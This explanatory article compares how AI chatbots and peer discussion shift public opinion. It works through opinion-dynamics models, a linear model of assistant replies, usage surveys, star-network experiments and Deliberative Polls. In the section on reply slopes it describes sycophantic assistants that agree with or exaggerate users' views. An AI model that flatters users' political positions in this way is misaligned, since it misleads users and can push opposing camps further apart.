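# How AI assistants and peer deliberation shape the distribution of public opinion

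## Background: opinion distributions, peer influence and a shared assistant

An opinion distribution is the number of people in a population who hold each position on a question. It shifts when people change their minds, and they often move a little toward or away from the views they hear in discussion with others. AI assistants are now another influence. An assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions in conversation, and a few of them serve a great many people. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and Google's of more than a billion monthly users for Gemini, though the two counts surely overlap.

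When people talk politics, each person's opinion comes to depend on the others'. People who consult ChatGPT in private don't hear each other, but they share a source that can draw their opinions together, push them apart or shift them all to one side. Predicting which will happen takes some definitions and a little algebra.

### Average, spread and camps

*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how opinions change in groups, treats an opinion as a subjective view, unlike a factual statement, which is true or false whoever makes it. Mathematical models need opinions expressed as numbers, which surveys can provide. In the European Social Survey, for instance, respondents place their view of European unification on a scale from 0 (it has already gone too far) to 10 (it should go further). Theorists usually prefer a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling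 either to 0 to 100 changes only the units.

Suppose half the people in a population hold an opinion at 30 and half at 70. The average is 50, although nobody holds that position. Spread is how far apart opinions are, and it can be measured in several ways. The gap between the two camps is 40 points. Everyone is 20 points from the average, so the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the average) is 20, and the variance, which is its square, is 400. A population with a single peak around 50, where most people are near the middle, could have the same average and standard deviation. If a poll reported only those two numbers, readers couldn't tell the two populations apart, even though they would be very different politically.

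Consensus means that nearly everyone holds nearly the same position. Polarization has two meanings. Issue polarization means that opinions gather in camps that are far apart on the scale. Affective polarization means that dislike between camps is growing, which can happen even if nobody's position on the issue changes.

Homogenization also needs careful definition, because people can become more alike in their positions, their arguments or their wording. Suppose two people both stand at 70 on a carbon tax, one because the state needs the revenue and the other because their house flooded. If both later give the same four reasons in the same order, their positions have not changed, but the population has lost some variety of argument. A single number per person does not capture that loss. Starnini and colleagues note that traditional models have largely ignored opinions expressed as text, so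 the algebra that follows covers only positions.

### Three rules for how people influence one another

*Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) describes a model of opinion change as a network of who influences whom, a starting opinion for each person, and a rule that turns the opinions of one moment into those of the next. The paper covers many such models. In the voter model, for example, a person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. For opinions on a continuous scale, three kinds of rule are enough for most of the comparison with assistants.

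DeGroot averaging is the simplest. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included. Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i at time t, and Wᵢⱼ for the weight that person i gives to person j, with each person's weights adding up to 1. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Suppose Ana's opinion is at 30 and Ben's is at 70. Ana gives Ben's opinion a weight of 0.2, Ben gives Ana's a weight of 0.1, and each puts the remaining weight on their own. After one round, Ana is at 38 and Ben is at 66. If they continue, they converge at about 56.7, which is closer to Ben's starting opinion because he gives less weight to Ana's opinion than she gives to his. DeGroot averaging also leads a large group to consensus, as long as everyone can influence everyone else through some chain of contacts and people keep some weight on their own view. The weights determine where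 the group converges. The group's average stays fixed if everyone has equal total influence, and otherwise drifts toward the people with more influence.

Real groups often stop well short of agreement, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule allows for that by adding anchoring. However often people hear from others, they keep some weight, λ, on the opinion they started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

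When λ is 0, the rule reduces to DeGroot averaging, and when λ is 1, a person's opinion never moves. If the camps at 30 and 70 listen to the whole population equally and everyone has a λ of 0.5, they settle at 40 and 60, however long they talk. With these equal weights, the share of the original gap that survives is λ. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) build on the rule in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* and cite experiments with human subjects and real-world data that support it.

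Bounded confidence is the idea that people ignore views too far from their own. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, each person moves to the average of all opinions within some distance ε of theirs:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over every person j with |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε.

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version, people meet in random pairs and move toward each other only if their opinions are within ε of each other. If ε is 30 points, the camps at 30 and 70 never influence each other, because they are 40 points apart. Adding a third group of equal size at 50 changes the outcome. The people at 30 are close enough to the middle group to move to 40, and those at 70 move to 60. On the next round everyone is within 30 points of everyone else, and they all move to 50. A group of moderates can therefore matter a great deal under this rule, but the average doesn't show their effect because it stays at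 50 throughout.

So the same two camps can merge, settle at 40 and 60, or stay where they are. We can predict very little from the fact that people talked unless we also know who listened to whom and how firmly they held on to their first opinions. The three rules also don't cover everything people do. Starnini and colleagues also list distancing, in which people move away from a view they encounter, and random change.

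### How many people ask an assistant about politics

In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours talking through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, where others might have asked a friend or relative. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Johnson first had the chatbot list all the races on the ballot, then told it that he usually favors Republicans, but not those who belong to the Make America Great Again movement. An assistant can adapt its answer to a user's politics only if it has some sign of them, and Johnson stated his directly.

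AI assistants are now in common use in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 under slightly different question wording, and 24% use them every day. The most common purpose is searching for information, at 42% of adults. (NPR reports this as 42% of users, but Pew's figure is a share of all adults, equivalent to about six in seven users.) Only 13% of adults get news from chatbots. More adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use chatbots.

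Political use is much rarer, though estimates depend on the question asked. *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a Verasight poll of 1,000 US adults in March, found that 56% say they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. A sizeable minority do so at least sometimes, mostly to check a claim (24%) or learn about a current issue (23%). Regular use is less common. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August, found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, and another 11% at least once a week. By comparison, 42% get it from social media daily. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, a large relative increase, though a survey of that size has a margin of error of about four points.

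For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May how they expected to learn about candidates. Only 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot, while about four times as many (62%) expected to discuss the candidates with friends, family or colleagues. But 62% also expected to use Google Search, where many of them will see an AI summary whether they want one or not. To check a piece of midterm news, 37% of AP-NORC's respondents would first run an internet search, 5% would go to a friend or family member and 4% to a chatbot.

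Chatbot use is similar outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news is 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. The underlying YouGov survey (2026) covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, asked chatbots about things relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election.

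These users are disproportionately young and far from the political middle. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The figure was 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right, probably because they are more interested in news. An assistant's effect on a population will depend on where its users stand on the scale.

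### The assistant's reply as a straight line

To compare an assistant with peers, one needs a rule for what the assistant contributes. A reply to a political question has a position too: the point on the scale where a reader would place it. Suppose a user stands at x. A simple description of the reply is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν.

The formula comes from Tsirtsis and colleagues, who used it for AI that rewrites or explains the posts people send each other on a social network. It works just as well for a private conversation.

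The neutral point, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the position at which the assistant's reply matches the user's own. When x = ν, the formula returns ν, so the reply doesn't push the user in either direction.

The reply slope, m, is how far the reply's position moves when the user's position moves by one unit. At m = 0, everybody gets the same answer, ν. At m = 1, the reply matches the user's position. Above 1, it exaggerates the user's view, so a person somewhat to one side of the neutral point hears a case for going further. Tsirtsis and colleagues assume a slope between 0 and 1. Slopes of 1 or more go beyond their analysis but are worth considering because a sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with or flatter users whether or not that is warranted, has a slope near 1 or above it. Johnson suspected ChatGPT of this tendency, telling NPR that it "is just kind of a people pleaser."

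Users do not simply adopt what they read. Let w, the uptake, be the share of the distance to the reply that a user moves in one conversation. The new opinion is then

x′ = x + w(f(x) − x).

From the formula for the reply, f(x) − x equals (1 − m)(ν − x). Substitute that in, subtract ν from both sides, and the result is

x′ − ν = [1 − w(1 − m)] (x − ν).

One conversation therefore multiplies a user's distance from the neutral point ν by 1 − w(1 − m). Users move toward ν when m is below 1, stay where they are when m equals 1, and move farther from ν on the same side when m is above 1.

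Because the factor 1 − w(1 − m) is the same for every user, it also scales the population's standard deviation, the gap between camps, and the distance between the population's average and ν. The slope determines whether opinions bunch up or spread out. The neutral point does not affect the spread, but together with the slope it determines which way the average moves.

Researchers can estimate uptake by surveying people before and after a conversation, and the slope by asking a chatbot the same question while posing as users with different politics. The arithmetic below uses round numbers for illustration.

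### Half at 30, half at 70

Return to the two camps, and give the assistant a neutral point of 60 and its users an uptake of 0.2.

With a slope of 0, everyone hears a case for 60. People move a fifth of the way toward the reply, so those at 30 move to 36 and those at 70 move to 68. The average rises from 50 to 52, and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 40 to 32. With a slope of 1, each group hears its own view repeated, so opinions don't change.

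With a slope of 1.5, the assistant's reply to people at 30 sits at 15, and its reply to people at 70 sits at 75. If each camp moves a fifth of the way toward the reply it receives, the camps end up at 27 and 71. The gap between them grows from 40 to 44, as expected from an assistant that exaggerates, but the average falls from 50 to 49, even though the assistant's neutral point is 60. This happens because the lower camp started farther from 60, so exaggeration moved it farther. Treating the neutral point as the assistant's bias would therefore lead to the wrong prediction that average opinion rises.

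Without the assistant, people listen only to each other. If each person moves 20% of the way toward the average of the whole population, the camps move to 34 and 66. If people talk only within their own camp, nobody moves, because everyone they hear already agrees with them.

| What each person hears | Lower camp | Upper camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the start) | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
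| Assistant with slope 0 | 36 | 68 | 52 | 32 |
| Assistant with slope 1 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Assistant with slope 1.5 | 27 | 71 | 49 | 44 |
| The whole population | 34 | 66 | 50 | 32 |
| Their own camp only | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer narrows the gap by exactly as much as open discussion does, so a researcher would need to measure the average opinion as well as the spread to tell the two apart. In open discussion, people move toward a point determined by their own opinions, and that point would shift if their opinions did. The assistant's neutral point comes from outside the population, from training data and a company's decisions about how the assistant should answer. If ν happened to be 50, the two processes would have the same result, and users could not know that this was a coincidence.

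A mirroring assistant and talk within a camp are less alike than the table suggests. Both leave people's positions on the scale unchanged, but the scale doesn't measure confidence. People who talk with allies may pick up new arguments or become more confident, and a chatbot can have similar effects. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

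The effect on average opinion also depends on how many people use the assistant. In one survey, 15% of registered voters told Change Research they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. If only that share of each camp consulted the assistant with slope 0, the average would rise by 0.3 points instead of 2. Opinions can also change without changing votes. In a referendum where everyone above 50 votes yes, every row of the table gives the same tie. But if the camps had started at 48 and 70, the assistant with slope 0 would have raised the lower camp to 50.4, turning the tie into a unanimous yes vote.

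### Where the straight line breaks down

The linear reply is a simplification that fails most visibly at the ends of the scale. Positions must stay between 0 and 100, but the formula can produce replies outside that range. If the camp that started at 30 keeps returning to the assistant with slope 1.5, the formula puts the reply below 0 by the fifth conversation. A sensible fix is to cap replies at 0 and 100. The two camps then drift toward opposite ends of the scale and stop there.

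Repetition also makes the assistant with slope 0 look more powerful than it probably is. After ten conversations the formula puts the camps at about 57 and 61, close to consensus at a position set by the assistant. But suppose people are anchored, so that after each conversation they end up halfway between their starting opinion and where the conversation alone would have put them (the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with λ at 0.5). The lower camp then reaches 33 after one conversation and never passes 35, however many follow, and the upper camp settles at about 68. Whether a small effect grows with repetition depends on λ, and an experiment with a single conversation cannot show whether it does.

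Assuming the same uptake for everyone is also a simplification. People may well ignore an assistant whose answer is too far from their own view, just as they ignore each other under bounded confidence. Suppose users ignore any reply more than 25 points from their own position. The camp at 30 then ignores the assistant's case for 60, while the camp at 70 still moves to 68. The average falls from 50 to 49, whereas it would rise if both camps had the same uptake.

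Some replies do not fit the formula. An assistant that always answers five points above the user's own position has a slope of 1 and no neutral point, since its reply always differs from the user's position. With w at 0.2, it moves the camps to 31 and 71, which raises the average but keeps the gap at 40. Other replies have no obvious position. A survey of the arguments on both sides might act as one message at 50, or as two separate messages, with each reader keeping the one closer to their own view. The straight line is still useful because it has few parameters and researchers can measure each one, but an estimate of m from one part of the scale may not hold in another.

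### Errors that do not cancel

Some political questions have a correct answer, such as how much a tax raises or how many people crossed a border last year. When a large group answers such a question, individual mistakes cancel in the average. If N people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 20/√N. For a million people, that is 20/1000, or 0.02 points.

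A shared error, which all users receive from one source, does not cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose an assistant gives everyone an answer that is 5 points too high, and users move a fifth of the way toward it. Each person's own error shrinks by a fifth, but everyone also gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of error in the same direction. The average of a million people is now off by 1 point, about fifty times as much as before, and it would be off by the same amount with a billion people.

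Nearly everyone in this example would be right to say that the assistant helped them. The typical individual error has fallen from 20 points to about 16, because the assistant, which is off by 5, is more accurate than most people's first guess. But with these numbers, the assistant makes the group's average estimate more accurate only in groups smaller than 144 people, and makes it less accurate in larger ones. Equal-weight discussion among peers leaves the average unchanged, so it adds no error to it.

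This comparison makes the crowd look more accurate than a real public would be, because it assumes that people's errors are independent. But people read the same newspapers and learned the same things at school, so they share some errors. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01, the average of a million people is typically off by about 2 points, twice the assistant's contribution. If the assistant's mistake is unrelated to the mistakes people already share, consulting it slightly improves the average, to a typical error of about 1.9 points, because people give up a fifth of their old shared error in exchange for a smaller new one. So the harm from a shared assistant depends on how independent people's errors were before it arrived, and on whether its mistakes repeat the ones they already shared.

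A shared source can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK, the AI Security Institute asked participants to use either a chatbot or a search engine to research political issues, including immigration and climate change. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with both tools. On those topics, at least, the answers were more accurate than participants' earlier beliefs. But the trials measured individual knowledge, which can improve even as a small error shared by many people builds up.

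Competition between assistants should dilute a shared error. If four equally popular assistants made unrelated errors of about 5 points each, the error averaged across all their users would typically be 2.5 points, and at an uptake of 0.2 the population's average would be off by half a point instead of 1. In practice, some assistants are much more popular than others. Pew Research Center found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Gemini and smaller shares used each of the others. The errors may also be related. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine language models from five families edit posts on contested topics, and found that models from different families tilted the text in largely similar directions. They suggest this may come from training on much the same internet data. To the extent that this also holds for answers in conversation, switching from one assistant to another does little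 to restore the independence that a crowd's accuracy depends on.

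## One central source or many equal peers: the network experiments

Long before chatbots, researchers studied what happens when one person can influence everyone. Their standard example is a star network, in which one member, the hub, exchanges opinions with everyone else, and the others exchange opinions only with the hub. They usually compare it with a network in which everyone has the same number of contacts.

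### Why a hub's error does not cancel

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a large crowd that follows DeGroot averaging arrives at the truth. Each person starts with an estimate that contains an independent error. After enough rounds everyone agrees, and the position they agree on is a weighted average of the starting estimates:

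consensus = Σᵢ sᵢ xᵢ(0).

The weight sᵢ is person i's influence, and the influences add up to 1. People have more influence if others pay attention to them, especially others who are influential themselves. Golub and Jackson proved that, as the crowd grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero. Each person's error enters the consensus multiplied by their influence, so the errors cancel if every influence is tiny. But if one person's influence stays at a third, a third of that person's error remains, however many others join.

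In a star, the hub's influence stays at about a third as the group grows. Suppose each of n people gives equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. The hub then averages n opinions and everyone else averages two. Under this rule, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions they average, so the hub's influence is n/(3n − 2), which is 34% in a group of 40 and 33% in a group of a million. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the million people in the star will agree on an answer that is typically off by 6.7 points. With equal influence, they would typically be off by 0.02 points.

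Having several hubs doesn't solve the problem. Golub and Jackson also proved that a crowd fails to reach the truth if a small group of fixed size keeps at least a fixed share of everyone's attention as the crowd grows. A handful of AI assistants serving a whole country could be such a group. But the theorem assumes that nobody starts out with nearly perfect information. If the hub knew the truth and ignored everyone else, a crowd that listened to it would end up right. How quickly a crowd agrees doesn't affect whether it is right.

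### A source that never changes its mind

The hub of a star listens as well as talks. An assistant's position doesn't shift when a user disagrees with it in a private conversation, unless its developer later trains it on what users write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled an assistant that does learn from the population. Holding its position fixed at a gives a simpler rule, in which people give a weight β to the assistant and the rest to their peers:

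xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βa.

Under this rule, everyone's opinion eventually converges to the assistant's position, a, however small the assistant's weight, β. Peers only average the opinions they already hold, so nothing offsets the pull toward a. Suppose β is 1% and everyone has equal influence on their peers. Each round then closes 1% of the remaining distance between the population's average and a, so the distance halves about every 69 rounds. If the public starts at an average of 50 and the assistant's position is 60, the average reaches 55 after 69 rounds and 59 after about 230. With a weight of 0.1%, this takes about ten times as long.

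That result depends on people forgetting where they started. If everyone keeps a weight λ on their starting opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the average stops moving after covering this share of the distance to the assistant:

(1 − λ)β / [λ + (1 − λ)β].

With β at 1% and λ at 0.5, the average covers 1% of the distance, moving from 50 to 50.1, and stays there. It covers about 8% with λ at 0.1 and about half with λ at 0.01. A weak but constant influence therefore has a large effect only if people's attachment to their first opinions is similarly weak.

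Some fixed opinions can still do harm under anchoring. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, simulated the anchored rule on data from real networks and looked for the people who would shift the median opinion most if they became completely stubborn. In many cases, making a small fraction of the network stubborn could significantly change an election result.

### When a stronger signal wins fewer people

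Under bounded confidence, a fixed source can lose people by being too strong. Hegselmann and Krause (2015) studied this using "constant signals", which Starnini and colleagues say can represent charismatic leaders or the media. A constant signal's position never changes, and its strength is the number of people it counts as when others average the opinions they hear.

Suppose two camps of equal size are at 60 and 80, a signal is at 100, and people listen only to opinions within 20 points of their own. At first, only the upper camp is close enough to listen to the signal. The table shows the outcome for three signal strengths, where a strength of 1 means the signal counts as much as one whole camp.

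| Strength of the signal | Camps after one round | Where they end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 and 71 | Both near 71 |
| 1 | 70 and 80 | Both at 100 |
| 8 | 70 and 94 | One at 70, one at 100 |

Nobody ends up following the weak signal, because the lower camp pulls the upper camp out of the signal's range. At a strength of 1, the upper camp stays between the lower camp and the signal and gradually draws the lower camp upward. After four rounds the lower camp is at 83 and within the signal's range. The strongest signal moves the upper camp to 94 in a single round, which leaves the lower camp 24 points behind with nobody else in range.

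This can happen only if people ignore distant views and depend on others to bring them closer. Later experiments give mixed evidence that they do.

### Forty people, with and without a hub

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) is the most direct test of star networks against equal networks. Becker and colleagues recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and paid them more for accurate answers. The participants were in 13 equal networks, 13 star networks and 8 control groups, each with 40 people.

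Everyone first answered alone. People in the networks then had two rounds in which they saw their contacts' average answer and could revise their own. In the equal networks, each person had four contacts. In the star networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39. The screens looked the same in both, so participants couldn't tell whether the number they saw came from four people or one. The control groups could also revise twice, but saw nobody else's answers.

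The table shows the equal networks and control groups before and after the two revisions. The unit is the standard deviation of people's first answers to a question.

| Measure | Equal networks | Control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Error of the group's average | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.97 |

The group's average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 equal networks. DeGroot averaging with equal influence predicts the narrower spread, but it also predicts that the average won't move. Becker and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that people whose first answers were further from the truth tended to revise them more, even when they were equally far from their contacts' average. The more accurate people therefore ended up with more influence, although the network gave them no extra contacts.

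In the star networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the hub's first answer was on the same side of that average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The hub was on the same side as the truth for 30 of the 57 questions analysed, about what one would expect from choosing hubs at random. Opinions converged in the star networks too, so participants could not have used growing agreement to tell whether their hub was moving them towards the truth.

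An earlier experiment found less benefit from peer influence. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students to answer factual questions five times and let some of them see other people's answers between rounds. Those students' answers became more alike and they became more confident, but the group as a whole was hardly more accurate. In both experiments, seeing others' answers narrowed the spread. The results differ on whether the average improves, and even in the equal networks the improvement was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the narrowing is the safer finding to apply to political opinions.

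Peer influence can make people more accurate on politically divisive factual questions even when they hear only from their own side. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. People saw only the estimates of others in their own party, in networks where everyone had equal influence. Both parties became more accurate, and the gap between them shrank. Simple averaging within each party would have left the gap unchanged. But if the people who are most wrong revise most, both parties move toward the right answer and therefore toward each other. On a question with no right answer, such as how much a country should value equality over growth, they have no shared answer to move toward.

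Equal influence isn't always best, even for factual questions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tended to do better when a few first guesses were extremely high. Suppose the right answer is 1,000, nine people guess it exactly, and the tenth guesses 100,000. The average is 10,900, but a group that copied one randomly chosen member would be right nine times out of ten. This matters for questions such as how much a government spends on foreign aid, where guesses can be wildly high, but much less for opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, where nobody can be that far from the rest.

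### How well the update rules fit people

DeGroot averaging implies that a revised answer falls between a person's previous answer and the average they were shown. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, more than 80% of revisions fell in this range. Roughly 8–10% moved away from the average, and another 8–10% overshot it.

Among the revisions that fit, people moved 37% of the way toward their contacts' average the first time and 26% the second. Anchoring predicts that decline, unlike a fixed DeGroot weight. Participants were paid for accuracy on questions they had no reason to care about, so these figures probably overstate how far people would move in response to a political argument.

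The anchored rule has the longest experimental record. Ristache and colleagues cite Friedkin and Bullo, who judge it the only model of this kind to have been tested on people in a sustained series of experiments. Friedkin helped invent the rule, and a lack of tests isn't evidence against its rivals. Still, anchoring should be the default assumption when asking whether small effects will accumulate.

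The evidence for bounded confidence is weaker. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette (2015) in which people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other view. Their choice depended on their confidence relative to the other person's, and the distance between the two opinions made little difference. However, Balietti and colleagues (2021) found that people discussing wealth redistribution converged more with peers they felt close to. That supports the general idea that people listen to those similar to them, but feeling close to someone is different from holding an opinion within 20 points of theirs on a scale.

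People could also move away from views they dislike, so both peers and assistants could drive camps apart. In a field experiment, Bail and colleagues (2018) found that conservatives on Twitter could become more conservative after a bot showed them posts from the other side. But in controlled experiments by Takács and colleagues (2016), neither large disagreement nor dislike of the source reliably produced this effect, and people moved toward the other opinion more often than away from it. A follow-up by Keijzer and colleagues (2024) found weak evidence of movement away, and only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. Moving away seems to be a real but uncommon reaction, and a model that applies it to everyone would exaggerate polarization.

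Groups can also move apart without anyone being repelled by the other side. In an experiment by Mäs and Flache (2013), the exchange of arguments alone could account for polarization. If people who already lean one way mostly pick up new arguments for that side, each conversation can push them further in that direction.

### Where an assistant differs from a hub

The hub in a star gives everyone the same answer, which corresponds to a reply slope of 0. At that slope, an assistant with a weight of 1% would take 69 rounds to halve the population's distance from its neutral point. At a slope of 0.5 it would take 138 rounds, and at a slope of 1 it would never move anyone, however central it was. We can therefore infer little about an assistant's pull on opinion from its number of users unless we also know how much its answers vary with the user's opinion.

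Adapting to the user could also make an assistant more persuasive than a hub. In the bounded-confidence example, the camp at 60 was too far from a signal at 100 to be influenced by it. An assistant with a neutral point of 100 and a slope of 0.5 would give that camp a reply at 80, which is just within range. As the camp moved up, the replies would too. The assistant could eventually bring both camps to 100 without needing the upper one as a bridge.

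An assistant may also know more than any of its users, whereas Becker and colleagues chose their hubs at random. But a source is certain to improve a group's average only if it is more accurate than that average, which is harder than being more accurate than a typical member. If it is less accurate, whether it helps depends on the direction of its error. Suppose the truth is 60 and the public's average is 50. A source at 75 and a source at 45 are both off by 15 points. If people move a fifth of the way toward the source, the first raises the average to 55 and the second lowers it to 49.

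The hubs' mistakes also had little chance to accumulate across topics. Accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another (the correlations were about 0.03 to 0.04), so a hub that misled its group about calories might well improve the group's estimate of the number of candies. An assistant with a consistent political tilt would instead push people in the same direction on many questions, so a test on any one question would understate its overall effect on their politics.

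Being well informed doesn't guarantee influence. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025) gave each member of an 18-person network a clue that had a 70% chance of being right, then let people revise their guesses after seeing their contacts' guesses. A hub connected to everyone could see all the first guesses. If those guesses had matched the clues, a hub that followed the majority would have been right about 96% of the time. But hubs often stuck with their own first guess, and others copied them too rarely. Networks with a single hub often did poorly even when most of the clues were correct, which neither simple averaging nor fully rational updating predicted.

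In one type of network, the researchers then gave the hub no clue and told everyone so. With no initial opinion to defend, the hub made better use of what it saw, and people who disagreed with it became more willing to copy it. Users might similarly defer more to an assistant they believe has no opinions, even if that belief is wrong.

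## Deliberative Polls as a standard of comparison for chatbot conversations

In most of the network experiments, people saw one another's answers but not their reasons. Political discussions and chatbot replies are both full of reasons. To compare the two, researchers need a form of discussion they can repeat on many issues, with everyone's opinions recorded before and after. The Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is one such form. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, have its members read balanced material and discuss it in moderated small groups, and then survey them again.

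### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. It went as follows:

1. Before they saw any material, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).
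2. They received a briefing with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked it.
3. Organizers randomly assigned them to groups of about 13. A moderator, trained not to reveal any opinion, tried to make sure that each group covered the arguments on both sides.
4. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Group discussions and panels alternated all weekend, in sessions of 90 minutes.
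5. Participants rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. Nobody asked the groups to reach agreement, and there were no votes or shows of hands.

A control group of 844 people answered the same two surveys but did no reading or discussing.

Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier polls tested information on its own, people's opinions changed little or not at all. They give this as the reason to bring hundreds of people together, which is expensive, rather than just send them the briefing. An assistant also gives people information without a group to discuss it with, though unlike a briefing it can answer questions.

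### What happened to the gap between the parties

Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. After the weekend, their average positions were closer on 22 of the 26, and on 20 the change differed significantly from the control group's. The table gives three examples of narrowing and one exception, with ratings multiplied by ten to fit a scale from 0 to 100. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

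| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 33 → 24 | 71 → 47 | 38 → 23 |
| A government-funded bond for every newborn | 68 → 35 | 27 → 14 | 41 → 22 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 72 → 86 | 42 → 62 | 29 → 24 |
| A Green New Deal | 81 → 79 | 35 → 30 | 46 → 50 |

Both parties moved in the same direction on all four proposals, which averaging can't explain. If people had only moved toward the opinions around them, the two parties would have met somewhere in between. Republicans became less supportive of the newborn bond even though the Democrats in the room liked it much more. Participants must have been responding to something other than each other's positions, most likely the arguments. Fishkin and colleagues report that Democrats worried about the cost of several progressive proposals. A Deliberative Poll can therefore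 shift a population's average opinion a long way while narrowing the spread of opinions.

The narrowing was mostly confined to divisive issues. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 other proposals. People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 divisive proposals, but they could not have moved in any other direction. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, and it also showed a significant difference on all 26.

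Affective polarization also fell. On a 100-point warmth scale, Democrats' rating of the Republican Party rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the change to friendly contact between equals, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't offer.

It is less clear how long these effects last. Stanford FSI's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary of the follow-up surveys, calls the narrowing on issues short-term. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded, but more than a year later the two groups' voting intentions still differed dramatically.

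### Opinion mixing

The average and the spread don't show which people moved. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of a proposal persuade each other and trade places. The opinion distribution is exactly as before, although two people have changed their minds completely. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ (the Greek letter tau). They take every possible pair of people and check whether the one who rated a proposal higher before the discussion still does so afterwards:

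τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

The value of τ is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if as many pairs of people reverse their order as keep it. Adding five points to everyone's opinion leaves τ at 1, and so does halving everyone's distance from the average. The straight-line rule for an assistant's influence also predicts a τ of 1 if all users have the same uptake, because it moves everyone without changing their order.

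Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two large online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, in 32 countries, was about safety in virtual worlds, and the 2023 poll, in four countries, was about AI chatbots. Both had a randomly assigned control group that took the two surveys but did not deliberate. The figures in the table are medians across questions, except for the counts.

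| Measure | 2022, deliberated | 2022, surveys only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
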